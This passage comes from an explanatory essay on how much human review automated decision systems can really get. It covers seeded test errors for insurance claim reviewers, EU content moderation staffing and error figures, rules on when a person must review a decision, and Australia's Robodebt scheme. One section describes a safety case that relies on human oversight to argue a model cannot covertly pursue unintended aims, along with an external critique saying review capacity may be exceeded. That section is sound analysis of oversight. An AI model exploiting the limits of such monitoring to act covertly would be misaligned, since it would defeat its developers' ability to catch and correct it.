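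Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that used no AI and sped up payments to doctors, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, they denied nobody care. But a patient could still be left with a bill. Customers sued in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without ruling on their merits. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds has not checked it, whether or not PxDx counts as AI.

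### Seeding known errors

A seeded error is a known error that an organisation places among ordinary cases to see whether reviewers notice it. The insurer could run such a test as follows:

1. Collect past claims that the AI decided wrongly, and have two experienced people agree on the right decision with ample time and the full file.
2. Change the names and dates, and put the claims into the ordinary queue at unpredictable points. Include some claims that the AI decided correctly.
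3. Tell reviewers that the queue contains test claims, but not which ones.
4. Record whether the reviewer objects, and whether the objection identifies the actual error.
5. Remove each test claim before any payment or letter goes out, and then tell the reviewer the result.
6. Divide the number of seeded errors caught by the number seeded. This gives the detection rate, s.

The insurer seeds 100 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 75, so s = 0.75. The standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is about 4.3 percentage points with n = 100, and the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 82%. If reviewers check 24,000 claims and 1% are wrong, they will catch about 180 errors and miss about 60, though the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80. With 400 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 79%. An auditor also needs s to correct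 an estimated error rate for the errors reviewers miss.

A test with 100 seeded errors measures individual reviewers very poorly if 20 reviewers see only five each. Even if every reviewer had the same 75% chance of catching each error, about five of them would catch all five of their errors and about two would catch two or fewer. A manager who rewarded the first group and retrained the second would be acting on differences due to chance.

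The estimate is probably also somewhat optimistic, because every seeded error is one that somebody once caught, and the collection therefore leaves out errors that everyone overlooks.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched 250 screens, 10% of which contained a target, mixed with 50 extra screens that all contained one. The extra screens helped people find more of the targets in the original 250, with very few false alarms. With two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra screens showed it. Epping and colleagues found a related effect in a field experiment with 290 people who labelled medical images. When half of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the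 other images but raised more false alarms.

Airports already use seeding. Becker and colleagues describe a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. For the insurer, 100 seeded errors among 24,000 claims would raise the share of wrong claims only from 1% to about 1.4%, so any improvement in attention would probably be small. The kind of error seeded matters more, because if every one is a miscoded invoice, s measures how well reviewers notice miscoded invoices and may be a poor guide to how well they notice other errors.

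### Objections to correct decisions

A reviewer who objected to every claim would catch every seeded error. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a detection rate can change because people get better or worse at telling signals apart, or because they become more or less willing to report one. So the insurer also needs test claims that the AI decided correctly, to measure how often reviewers object to correct decisions.

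The insurer's reviewers dispute 3% of the 24,000 claims they check, or 720 a month. If they catch 180 real errors, the other 540 objections are to correct decisions. If every objection overturned the AI's decision, review would fix 180 errors and introduce 540, raising the total among the checked claims from 240 to 600. The review therefore needs a second person to spend 20 minutes on each disagreement. Without that second check, reviewers would have to object to fewer than one in 132 correct decisions to fix more errors than they introduced.

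*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Spoiled decisions may help explain this shortfall. The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on creating content.

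The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested much weaker AI than is available now. More recent medical trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several, including one from 2026, in which physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. These results support the accuracy argument against letting an unaided reviewer overrule a better system. That argument is weaker when a reviewer can only send a claim for a second look.

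### Finding a sustainable workload

Seeded errors can also show how many claims a reviewer can handle in a day. Reid and colleagues suggest establishing the right answers under generous conditions and then measuring what people catch under their real workload. The insurer could go further and vary the load, assigning it to days at random, because naturally busy days may also bring unusual claims, such as those after a storm. With six hours of checking a day and 20 working days a month, it might get these invented results:

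| Claims per reviewer per day | Minutes per claim | Seeded errors missed | Real errors the team catches per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.0 | 24% | 122 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 25% | 180 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 27% | 234 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 38% | 248 |
| 120 | 3.0 | 55% | 216 |

The miss rate barely changes up to 80 claims a day and then rises steeply. With 400 seeded errors at each load, the insurer could be confident that a 38% miss rate is worse than 25%, but it couldn't tell 27% from 25%. It could sensibly stay at 60 claims a day, or test 80 further before adopting it. Reviewing the 2,000 seeded claims alone would take about 174 hours.

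The team catches more errors in total at 100 claims a day than at 60, because it reviews so many more claims. An insurer that only wanted to find the most errors per hour might reasonably accept the higher miss rate. The lower load is better for claims that need prior review, because each claimant depends on the check of their own claim.

### What speed and override rates can show

Approval can be too fast for anyone to have checked the decision, as with an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. Slower approval doesn't prove that anyone checked it, because a reviewer may open a file and think about something else. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered took longer to report that there was no T on the screen, so a long review can even be a sign of inattention.

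Changes in review speed are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. Either could mean reviewers are paying less attention, though practice and better software also make people faster.

An override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers overturn, depends on both how often the system errs and how alert the reviewers are. The insurer's reviewers correctly overturn 180 of 24,000 decisions, or 0.75%. That rate would result if 1% of decisions were wrong and reviewers caught three quarters of the errors, or if 3% were wrong and they caught one quarter. Seeded errors can distinguish the two cases because the insurer knows how many it planted and can calculate the share that reviewers catch.

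A large study of software review has the same limitation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. Approvals of human-written code showed no such trend over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Their comments did not become less specific, so a manager reading them would have had little warning that approvals were rising. But Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the AI's code improved. Their data doesn't include counts of defects found after the code went into use, which would be the best test.

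### Review capacity as an assumption in a safety case

Developers sometimes rely on human review when they argue that an AI system is safe. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm.

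*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the comparison between AI systems and employees because AI systems act faster, their mistakes are more likely to coincide, and their output "may exceed realistic human review capacity." The people overseeing them are also subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. The review questions the premise about employees too. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, without anyone having to be stealthy.

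The external reviewers support their objection about capacity with argument alone. They could hardly have measured capacity, because the safety case doesn't specify in practical terms what the oversight consists of. To answer the objection, Google DeepMind would have to state how much output people are supposed to check, how long a proper check takes and how many planted faults the checkers find. Some checks take far longer than checking an insurance claim. The external review of this safety case, for example, took six people about four person-months.

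## What content moderation staffing shows

Few organisations have outgrown their human reviewers as much as social media companies, and European law requires them to publish figures on their moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, these platforms must report at least twice a year on what they remove, how often their automated systems are wrong, and their moderators' qualifications and languages. They must also give users a reason for each removal or restriction, and a public database collects these reasons.

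*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million statements from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 40 a second. The researchers compared the database with the platforms' own reports and found large discrepancies. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took against users' posts on its own initiative, but the database held only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as decisions made by people on the day the post appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. It also reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

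Some of these disagreements may come from different ways of counting, and Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right. The figures still give a rough idea of the balance between people and machines, but small differences between platforms mean little.

### TikTok's staff and removals

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to its October filing (Euronews, 2024). For the first half of 2026 it reported 3,738, which is 41% fewer than two years earlier but 64 more than in the second half of 2025 (Social Media Today). Its monthly audience in the EU grew from about 136 million in October 2023 to 189 million in the first half of 2026.

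The company removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. People were therefore involved in about 6.1 million removals, or roughly 14 per moderator per working day. Moderators also review posts they decide to leave up, users' reports and appeals, and the count of removals doesn't include this work.

TikTok's removal totals for the two halves of 2025 are not comparable, so they don't show that removals rose as headcount fell. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals for the first half, and the company reported 112 million for the second. The later total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

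According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that its automated systems made 93.8% of its 112 million removal decisions in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of the automated decisions were confirmed as correct. That makes about 105 million automated removals. If the remaining 2.4% were wrong, the systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

The reliability of this estimate depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If auditors checked a random sample, 2.5 million is a fair estimate, subject to their own mistakes. If TikTok counted every removal as correct unless an appeal succeeded, the true number is higher, because many people never appeal. The drop from the 99.2% accuracy TikTok reported for the first half of 2025 to 97.6% doesn't show that moderation got worse, because the earlier figure covered its moderation systems as a whole and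 a different mix of content.

Worldwide figures are also a reason for some caution. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and later reinstated 8.36 million of them, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is twice the share of automated removals in Europe that TikTok counted as wrong. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the worldwide one covers only videos and includes removals by people.

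Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its overturn rate can't be used as an error rate for all moderation decisions, because appealed cases are not a random sample of them.

### Errors that an accuracy figure leaves out

The 97.6% figure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. It doesn't count harmful posts that stayed up. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches, is meant to account for those. A platform that removed only the most blatant posts could have high precision but low recall.

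Trujillo and colleagues collected the values that platforms reported for their automated systems in the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 96.3% | 99.96% |

The recall column can't be used to rank the platforms. YouTube's figures imply that its system catches almost every bad advertisement but almost no bad posts. That is surely wrong, so the company must have calculated two different things. TikTok's recall of 93.8% is identical to the share of its removals that were automated, so it looks as if TikTok divided automated removals by all removals. That calculation counts a harmful post as missed only if a moderator later removed it, and leaves out posts that nobody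 noticed.

Facebook's lower figure may well be less misleading than the accuracy of 100%, after rounding, that the company also reported. Both figures can be true. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the system removes 520 of them, misses the other 480, and also removes 22 harmless posts. It has made 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, even though it left almost half of the harmful posts online.

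Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also uses a denominator that makes its error rate look small. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. If users produced 200 billion, up to 200 million removals could have been wrong. An insurer could similarly make its error rate look small by dividing its wrongful denials by all the claims it received, most of which it paid.

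To measure how much harmful content stays up, people have to check content that the system left alone. Meta labels samples to estimate prevalence, the proportion of violating content that remains. Between two reports, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the increase to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The estimate can therefore rise by about half while the posts stay much the same, so a volume limit tied to it would require auditors to keep their standards constant. Meta also says it will start using AI to measure prevalence, which will make the next figures harder to compare with these.

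### A separate capacity for each language

A moderator who reads only English can't check a post in Estonian, so the capacity condition has to hold in each language separately. A platform can have moderators with spare time in one language while posts in another go unread. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, though it said its staff covered at least one official language of every EU country.

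The Daily Dot describes an early filing in which X reported 2,294 moderators for the EU. Fewer than a tenth of them worked primarily in a language other than English, including 81 in German, 52 in French, 20 in Spanish and two in Italian. X had 115 million users in the EU, or about 50,000 per moderator, almost exactly the same ratio as TikTok in 2026, but that overall ratio does not ensure careful review of posts in Italian.

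*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025) compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. It takes staff numbers from six companies' DSA reports between 2023 and 2024, and estimates the amount of content from a full day of tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. Per tweet, X had 7% to 9% as many moderators for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as for English. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although there were 78 times as many tweets in Italian.

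YouTube distributed its moderators more evenly. Most EU languages had more moderators per video than English, but Spanish and Portuguese were exceptions. The three languages spoken widely outside Europe averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube, compared with 7.5% on X. About 16 million EU users of X, 8 million of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat lived in countries where the platform reported no moderators for the national language. Núñez Cansado and Quintana Gómez (2026) also found the best language coverage at TikTok and YouTube and critical gaps at LinkedIn and X.

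These comparisons are less reliable for languages such as Spanish, because reports written for the EU may not list everyone who moderates posts from Latin America. The number of moderators also doesn't measure how well the automated systems work in a language. But a company with no moderator for a language can't check its system's decisions in that language, or easily find out whether they need checking.

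The insurer's 20 reviewers could have the same problem. If only two of them understand medical bills, the team can properly check 2,400 medical claims a month, even though it can review 24,000 claims in total.

### What more moderators would achieve

Platforms' own reports don't show how much harm a given number of moderators prevents. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for hate speech on Twitter, now X. The researchers started with all 375 million tweets and retweets posted publicly in 24 hours in September 2022. They drew twelve samples from the original tweets, one for each of eight languages and one for English tweets from each of four countries. Each sample had 30,000 tweets chosen at random and 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies and reposts they had received within ten minutes. The twelve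 samples had 540,000 tweets in total.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. In a strict use of seeded errors, the researchers planted four known examples in every batch of 2,500 and returned the whole batch if the annotator missed one. The annotators still agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, though hate speech is harder to recognise than an insurance claim for a burst pipe that isn't covered.

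About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 a day in the eight languages. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and users had probably deleted some of those themselves. Twitter removed hateful tweets barely more often than others. Calls for violence disappeared about as often as milder hate, and tweets that attracted more attention were, if anything, less likely to disappear. The removal rate was 29 percentage points higher for scams than for neutral tweets, and 17 points higher for adult content, so Twitter was able to enforce rules when it gave them priority.

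X's reported recall of 98.7% for 2025 looks strange next to this result. The study doesn't disprove the later figure, because it covers one kind of violation in an earlier period, mostly under the previous owner. But it shows how different a platform's record can look when outsiders choose the posts and decide which ones break the rules.

The researchers then tested whether AI could do the job alone. Publicly available hate speech classifiers either missed much of the hate or flagged a lot of harmless content, because ordinary insults use language similar to hate speech. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, caught most of the hate but had very low precision, meaning that much of what it flagged wasn't hate. The researchers gave it a single prompt and no examples, so the test doesn't show how well a platform could do with a current model and its own data. Disagreement among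 the human annotators would limit how well any model could score.

The classifiers were much better at putting tweets in order. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest, so moderators who started at the top would find many of them. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a process, ranking tweets by their score and by early engagement. The number of tweets that people can review in a day is

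M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators, r is the number of tweets each reviews per hour, h is the hours they work in a day and k is the number of moderators who look at each tweet. The researchers assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three moderators per tweet. Each look lasts 36 seconds, and one moderator's working day is enough for 267 finished tweets. They also assumed that 31% of moderators work on hate speech, since that was hate speech's share of X's manual decisions in 2024.

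Based on figures in The Daily Dot, X's 81 German-speaking moderators would provide about 25 people to handle hate speech, who together could review some 6,700 tweets a day. Its 20 Spanish-speaking moderators would provide about six, who could review 1,650. But Spanish accounted for 6.7% of original tweets and German for 0.7%, so German had nearly 40 times as many moderators per tweet as Spanish.

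In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, moderators would see about 25% of hateful tweets in German and about 1% in Spanish, a share the paper calls "coverage". The best classifier ranked hate better in Spanish than in German, so the shortage of moderators explains the Spanish result. In Arabic, the classifier ranked hate poorly and there were too few moderators, so the platform would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as for German to reach similar coverage.

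Moderators would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages for which X reported staff. Exposure can fall a good deal even when moderators see few of the hateful tweets, because two thirds of those tweets attracted no engagement in their first ten minutes and the top 11% attracted 80% of the engagement.

Tonneau and colleagues also worked out the cost of doing better, starting from an hourly wage of $20 for English and adjusting it for local prices elsewhere. They expressed it as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

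| Moderators per tweet | Tweets per hour | Positions needed to prevent 80% of exposure | Share of revenue | Positions needed to review 80% of hateful tweets | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 4,442 | 2.8% |

The cheapest option costs a sixth as much as the most expensive because it uses one 18-second review instead of three 36-second reviews. The simulation assumes that moderators correctly remove every hateful tweet they see, so it can't measure how much accuracy the platform would lose with faster reviews. A detection rate of 75%, like the insurer's, would reduce the 24.5% to about 18%.

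Two other assumptions affect the result. The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure prevented, although moderators can't undo engagement that has already happened. The estimate therefore depends on how well early engagement predicts later engagement, and it is probably too high where the prediction fails. The staff numbers could instead make the estimate too low, because they come from X after large layoffs, and Twitter in 2022 probably had more moderators.

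Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. Their evidence is good for German, where preventing 80% of exposure would cost about $21 million a year. At their assumed wage, that would pay for about 470 positions, compared with the 25 implied by X's filing. For English, the cost would be 1.3% of revenue. The evidence is less convincing for all eight languages together, because the cost would be 7.9% of revenue, a large sum that better detection in Arabic or Turkish would clearly reduce.

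They call the spending feasible partly because it is below the maximum fines, which are 10% of worldwide turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act and were €50 million under the German law in force at the time. A company would presumably also consider how likely it is to pay the maximum. Germany's law seems to have had little effect on Twitter's removals, since hateful tweets in German disappeared no more often than those in the languages of countries without such a law.

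### Meta's move to AI review

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. According to the announcement, quoted in Social Media Today, the company would introduce the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still guide the process, while AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. Meta had long paid moderators from companies like Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

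*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that AI was handling half of Meta's content review by June and that the company wanted to raise this to 90% by the end of the year. The title slightly overstates the plan, since the 90% refers to review tasks, not staff. Still, if the total number of tasks stayed the same, people would do only a fifth as many reviews as they did in June.

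Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been a mess, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half their former size. The employees said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts it should have left up. They also said it had become harder for users to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more violations. It also said users can appeal.

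Both accounts could be true. An average across all posts gives little weight to a small language or a rare kind of case, and employees who deal with complaints mostly see mistakes. Unhappy insiders are not a random sample either, and some of them had reason to fear for their jobs. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing its error rates for each language, how it chose the test cases, and who decided the correct answers.

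It would also help to know how much time the people in the comparison had for each item. Tonneau and colleagues cite a range of 600 to 800 items a day for moderators at large platforms, which leaves about 36 to 48 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. If that is too little for a difficult post, a system could outperform moderators working at that pace by 13% and still do worse than people with enough time.

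Even if Meta's figure is right, making about 15% more decisions would cancel the gain, and automation makes far larger increases possible.

### Capping removals or capping posts

None of these companies limited its decisions to the number its moderators could review, so their figures can't show whether a cap would have reduced errors or how much harmful content it would have left online. They also can't show the effect of TikTok's staff cuts, because the company changed what it counted during the same period. But we can use them to estimate roughly how much human review a cap would require, which depends greatly on which decisions it covers.

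TikTok's systems removed about 98 million items in the EU without human review in the first half of 2026. If each of its 3,738 moderators had 120 hours a month for checking, like the insurer's reviewers, they would have had 2.7 million hours over those six months. That is 99 seconds for each automated removal if they did nothing else. Checking every removal once for 36 seconds would take a bit more than a third of their time, and checking each one three times would take slightly more time than they have. Many of the items are comments, which people can read quickly, but others are videos, which may take several minutes to check.

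So a rule that a person must check every removal is more feasible than the volume makes it seem, although it would take moderators away from users' reports and appeals. If TikTok kept posts up until a moderator approved their removal, harmful posts would keep spreading in the meantime. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), a study of the DSA database, found that automation is associated with faster moderation, and a platform that waited for approval would lose some of that speed. It could instead remove posts at once and have a person check them within a day or so, which would shorten wrongful removals but not prevent them.

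Checking every video uploaded to TikTok would require almost a million full-time reviewers, even if they spent only 36 seconds on each, which is too short to watch most of them to the end. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, so users uploaded about 35 billion. If TikTok limited uploads to what a few thousand people could check, it could not survive in anything like its present form. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for it openly rather than present it as a staffing rule.

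The insurer faces a somewhat different choice, because paying a claim is as much a decision as denying it, and the insurer records both. A platform makes most of its decisions by leaving posts up. If a cap counted only removals, a platform could comply by removing fewer posts, and the harm would then come from the posts it left up, where its published figures are weakest.

DSA reports also lack some of the data a regulator would need to set a cap based on review capacity. Platforms report how many moderators they have for each language, but not how many posts users write in that language, how many of those posts moderators examine, or how long a proper check takes. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* recommends that platforms publish the volume of content in each language, the workload their moderators can handle and the prevalence of harmful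 content. With those figures, outsiders could at least work out in which languages a platform makes more decisions than its moderators could check.

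## Deciding which decisions a person must review every time

A sampling audit does not help most of the people the AI has wronged. The insurer's AI makes 10,000 wrong decisions a month. A random sample of 1,000 claims will include about ten of them, which reviewers can correct, but the other 9,990 will stand. To give each wronged claimant a 50% chance of review, the insurer would have to sample half of all claims, which would take 50,000 hours a month.

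An audit sometimes helps people outside the sample. If reviewers find that the AI has misread one policy clause since March, the insurer can search its records for every claim that depended on that clause and reopen them all. This works only when errors have a common cause that someone can search for, and it corrects decisions only after they have taken effect. By then, it may be too late to help a claimant who needed an operation in April. A person has to check every decision of that kind before it takes effect, and the insurer can do this for only a small fraction of its claims.

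### Five tests for prior review

The most obvious test is severity, or how much a wrong decision would harm the person it affects. Suppose a proper check of a serious claim takes 12 minutes, or about $8 of a reviewer's time. If 1% of such decisions are wrong and reviewers notice 75% of errors, then, ignoring delay, the check is worth its cost when an error would do more than about $1,070 of damage. The insurer has to count the claimant's loss as well as its own, because a wrongful denial saves the insurer money.

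A decision is reversible if correcting it later would put things right. If an insurer pays for a car repair three months late, with interest, the owner ends up roughly where they should have been. But approving treatment three months late can't do the same for a patient whose cancer spread in the meantime. An insurer can easily reverse a refusal to pay for insulin today, but next week may be too late, so reversibility often depends on whether an appeal would finish before the harm happens.

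Some claimants have a legal right to a human decision. The insurer can't weigh that right against cost, so a person must decide their claims even if the AI has an excellent record on similar ones.

Novelty is a reason for full review because an error rate measured on last year's claims is poor evidence about a kind of claim the AI has never handled, such as the first claims under a new flood policy. Once people have checked several hundred flood claims and found few errors, the insurer can review only a sample. A new version of the model would make every claim novel, so the insurer would do better to let the new version decide a few thousand claims before it takes over the rest.

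Finally, the insurer should ask whether the claimant can notice an error and contest it. Someone who gets a denial letter with clear reasons has a fair chance of doing both. But someone whose hospital bill the AI underpaid by $400 may assume that the policy works that way, and a patient with dementia may never open the letter, so appeals offer these people very little protection.

Far too many claims would need review if meeting any one test were enough. If the insurer denies 19% of its claims, as the US insurers in KFF's data did, and a person spends 12 minutes reviewing each denial, it needs 38,000 hours of review a month and has 2,400. A legal right should be enough on its own, and novelty should be enough for a short period. Otherwise, it seems sensible to require review only when an error would be severe and is unlikely to be corrected in time, because the harm is permanent or the claimant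 won't notice the error or can't contest it.

| Claim and AI decision | What settles it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| $150 windscreen repair, denied | Small loss, easy to reverse and contest | Audit and appeal |
| $30,000 operation, refused before treatment | Severe and perhaps permanent; some laws require a clinician | Prior review |
| $9,000 roof repair, paid in full | Any error costs the insurer, not the claimant | Audit |
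| Home care for a patient with dementia, ended | Severe, and the patient may be unable to contest it | Prior review |
| Hospital bill, underpaid by $40 | Hard to notice, but a small loss | Audit |
| First claims under a new flood policy | No record of the AI's errors | Prior review for the first few hundred |

The insurer should sort claims by facts that the AI doesn't produce, such as the amount claimed and the type of treatment. If the AI judged severity itself, a misreading that led to a wrong decision could also keep the claim away from a reviewer.

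Prior review doesn't guarantee a correct decision either, because reviewers miss some errors. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people have become the safety feature of otherwise unsafe systems, and that their presence can shield the makers from liability. This is a good reason not to use prior review to make up for a bad system. If the AI got a fifth of home care decisions wrong, the insurer should stop using it for them.

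### What the law requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and its context. The rule doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision.

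When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The article doesn't set a number of reviewers for any other kind of system, and it sets no minimum review time.

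These duties don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI within regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but doesn't mention settling claims, so the list might not cover the insurer's system.

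When the duties apply, regulators will still have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that setting clear standards for this remains a challenge. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody specifies how to provide the oversight or who the overseer is.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. For most of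 the insurer's claims, this probably amounts to a right of appeal, which takes up reviewers' time only when somebody uses it. The article is stricter about decisions based on health data, which generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically but restricts how they handle complaints about it. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording leaves room for staff to supervise at a higher level without reading every complaint, and points out that whether they must read each one could involve enormous amounts of labour. If supervision is enough, a platform could comply with far fewer staff, though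 a user whose complaint nobody read might see little difference from an automated answer.

California has the most specific rule. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 1120* (2024), a health insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

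The California law sets only maximum times for a decision. The insurer must decide within five business days in ordinary cases, 72 hours in urgent ones, and 30 days when the patient has already had the treatment. If requests double and the number of clinicians stays the same, the insurer can meet these deadlines by having clinicians spend half as long on each file.

Even when the law requires a clinician to decide, the review can be a formality. The California State Assembly's legislative analysis, *SB 1120*, shows that state law already reserved these decisions for clinicians before the AI provisions. The Cigna doctors who rejected claims in batches were licensed. The new duty to consider each patient's history and circumstances addresses this problem more directly, but a regulator would need to see review times to enforce it.

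None of these four laws sets a staffing level or a ratio of reviewers to decisions.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear case of volume rising after an agency removed human checks. The Department of Human Services had for years compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. This comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The department had the resources to investigate only about 20,000 of them, and chose those with the highest risk.

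Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that a compliance officer handled each investigation. The officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if these didn't settle the matter, generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could estimate income from the annual tax figure only after trying every other way to find out what the person had actually earned.

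In 2016 the department moved this process online. The system sent letters automatically, and the department stopped asking employers for evidence. Recipients had to find their own, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. If they didn't supply it, the system calculated a debt from the tax data. The department was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases it had previously investigated in a year. It planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number. In 2016, 126,571 people received debt notices under the new system.

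The calculation spread a person's reported income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. Their A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would then count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight for which they had truthfully declared none, and could issue a bill for benefits they had been entitled to.

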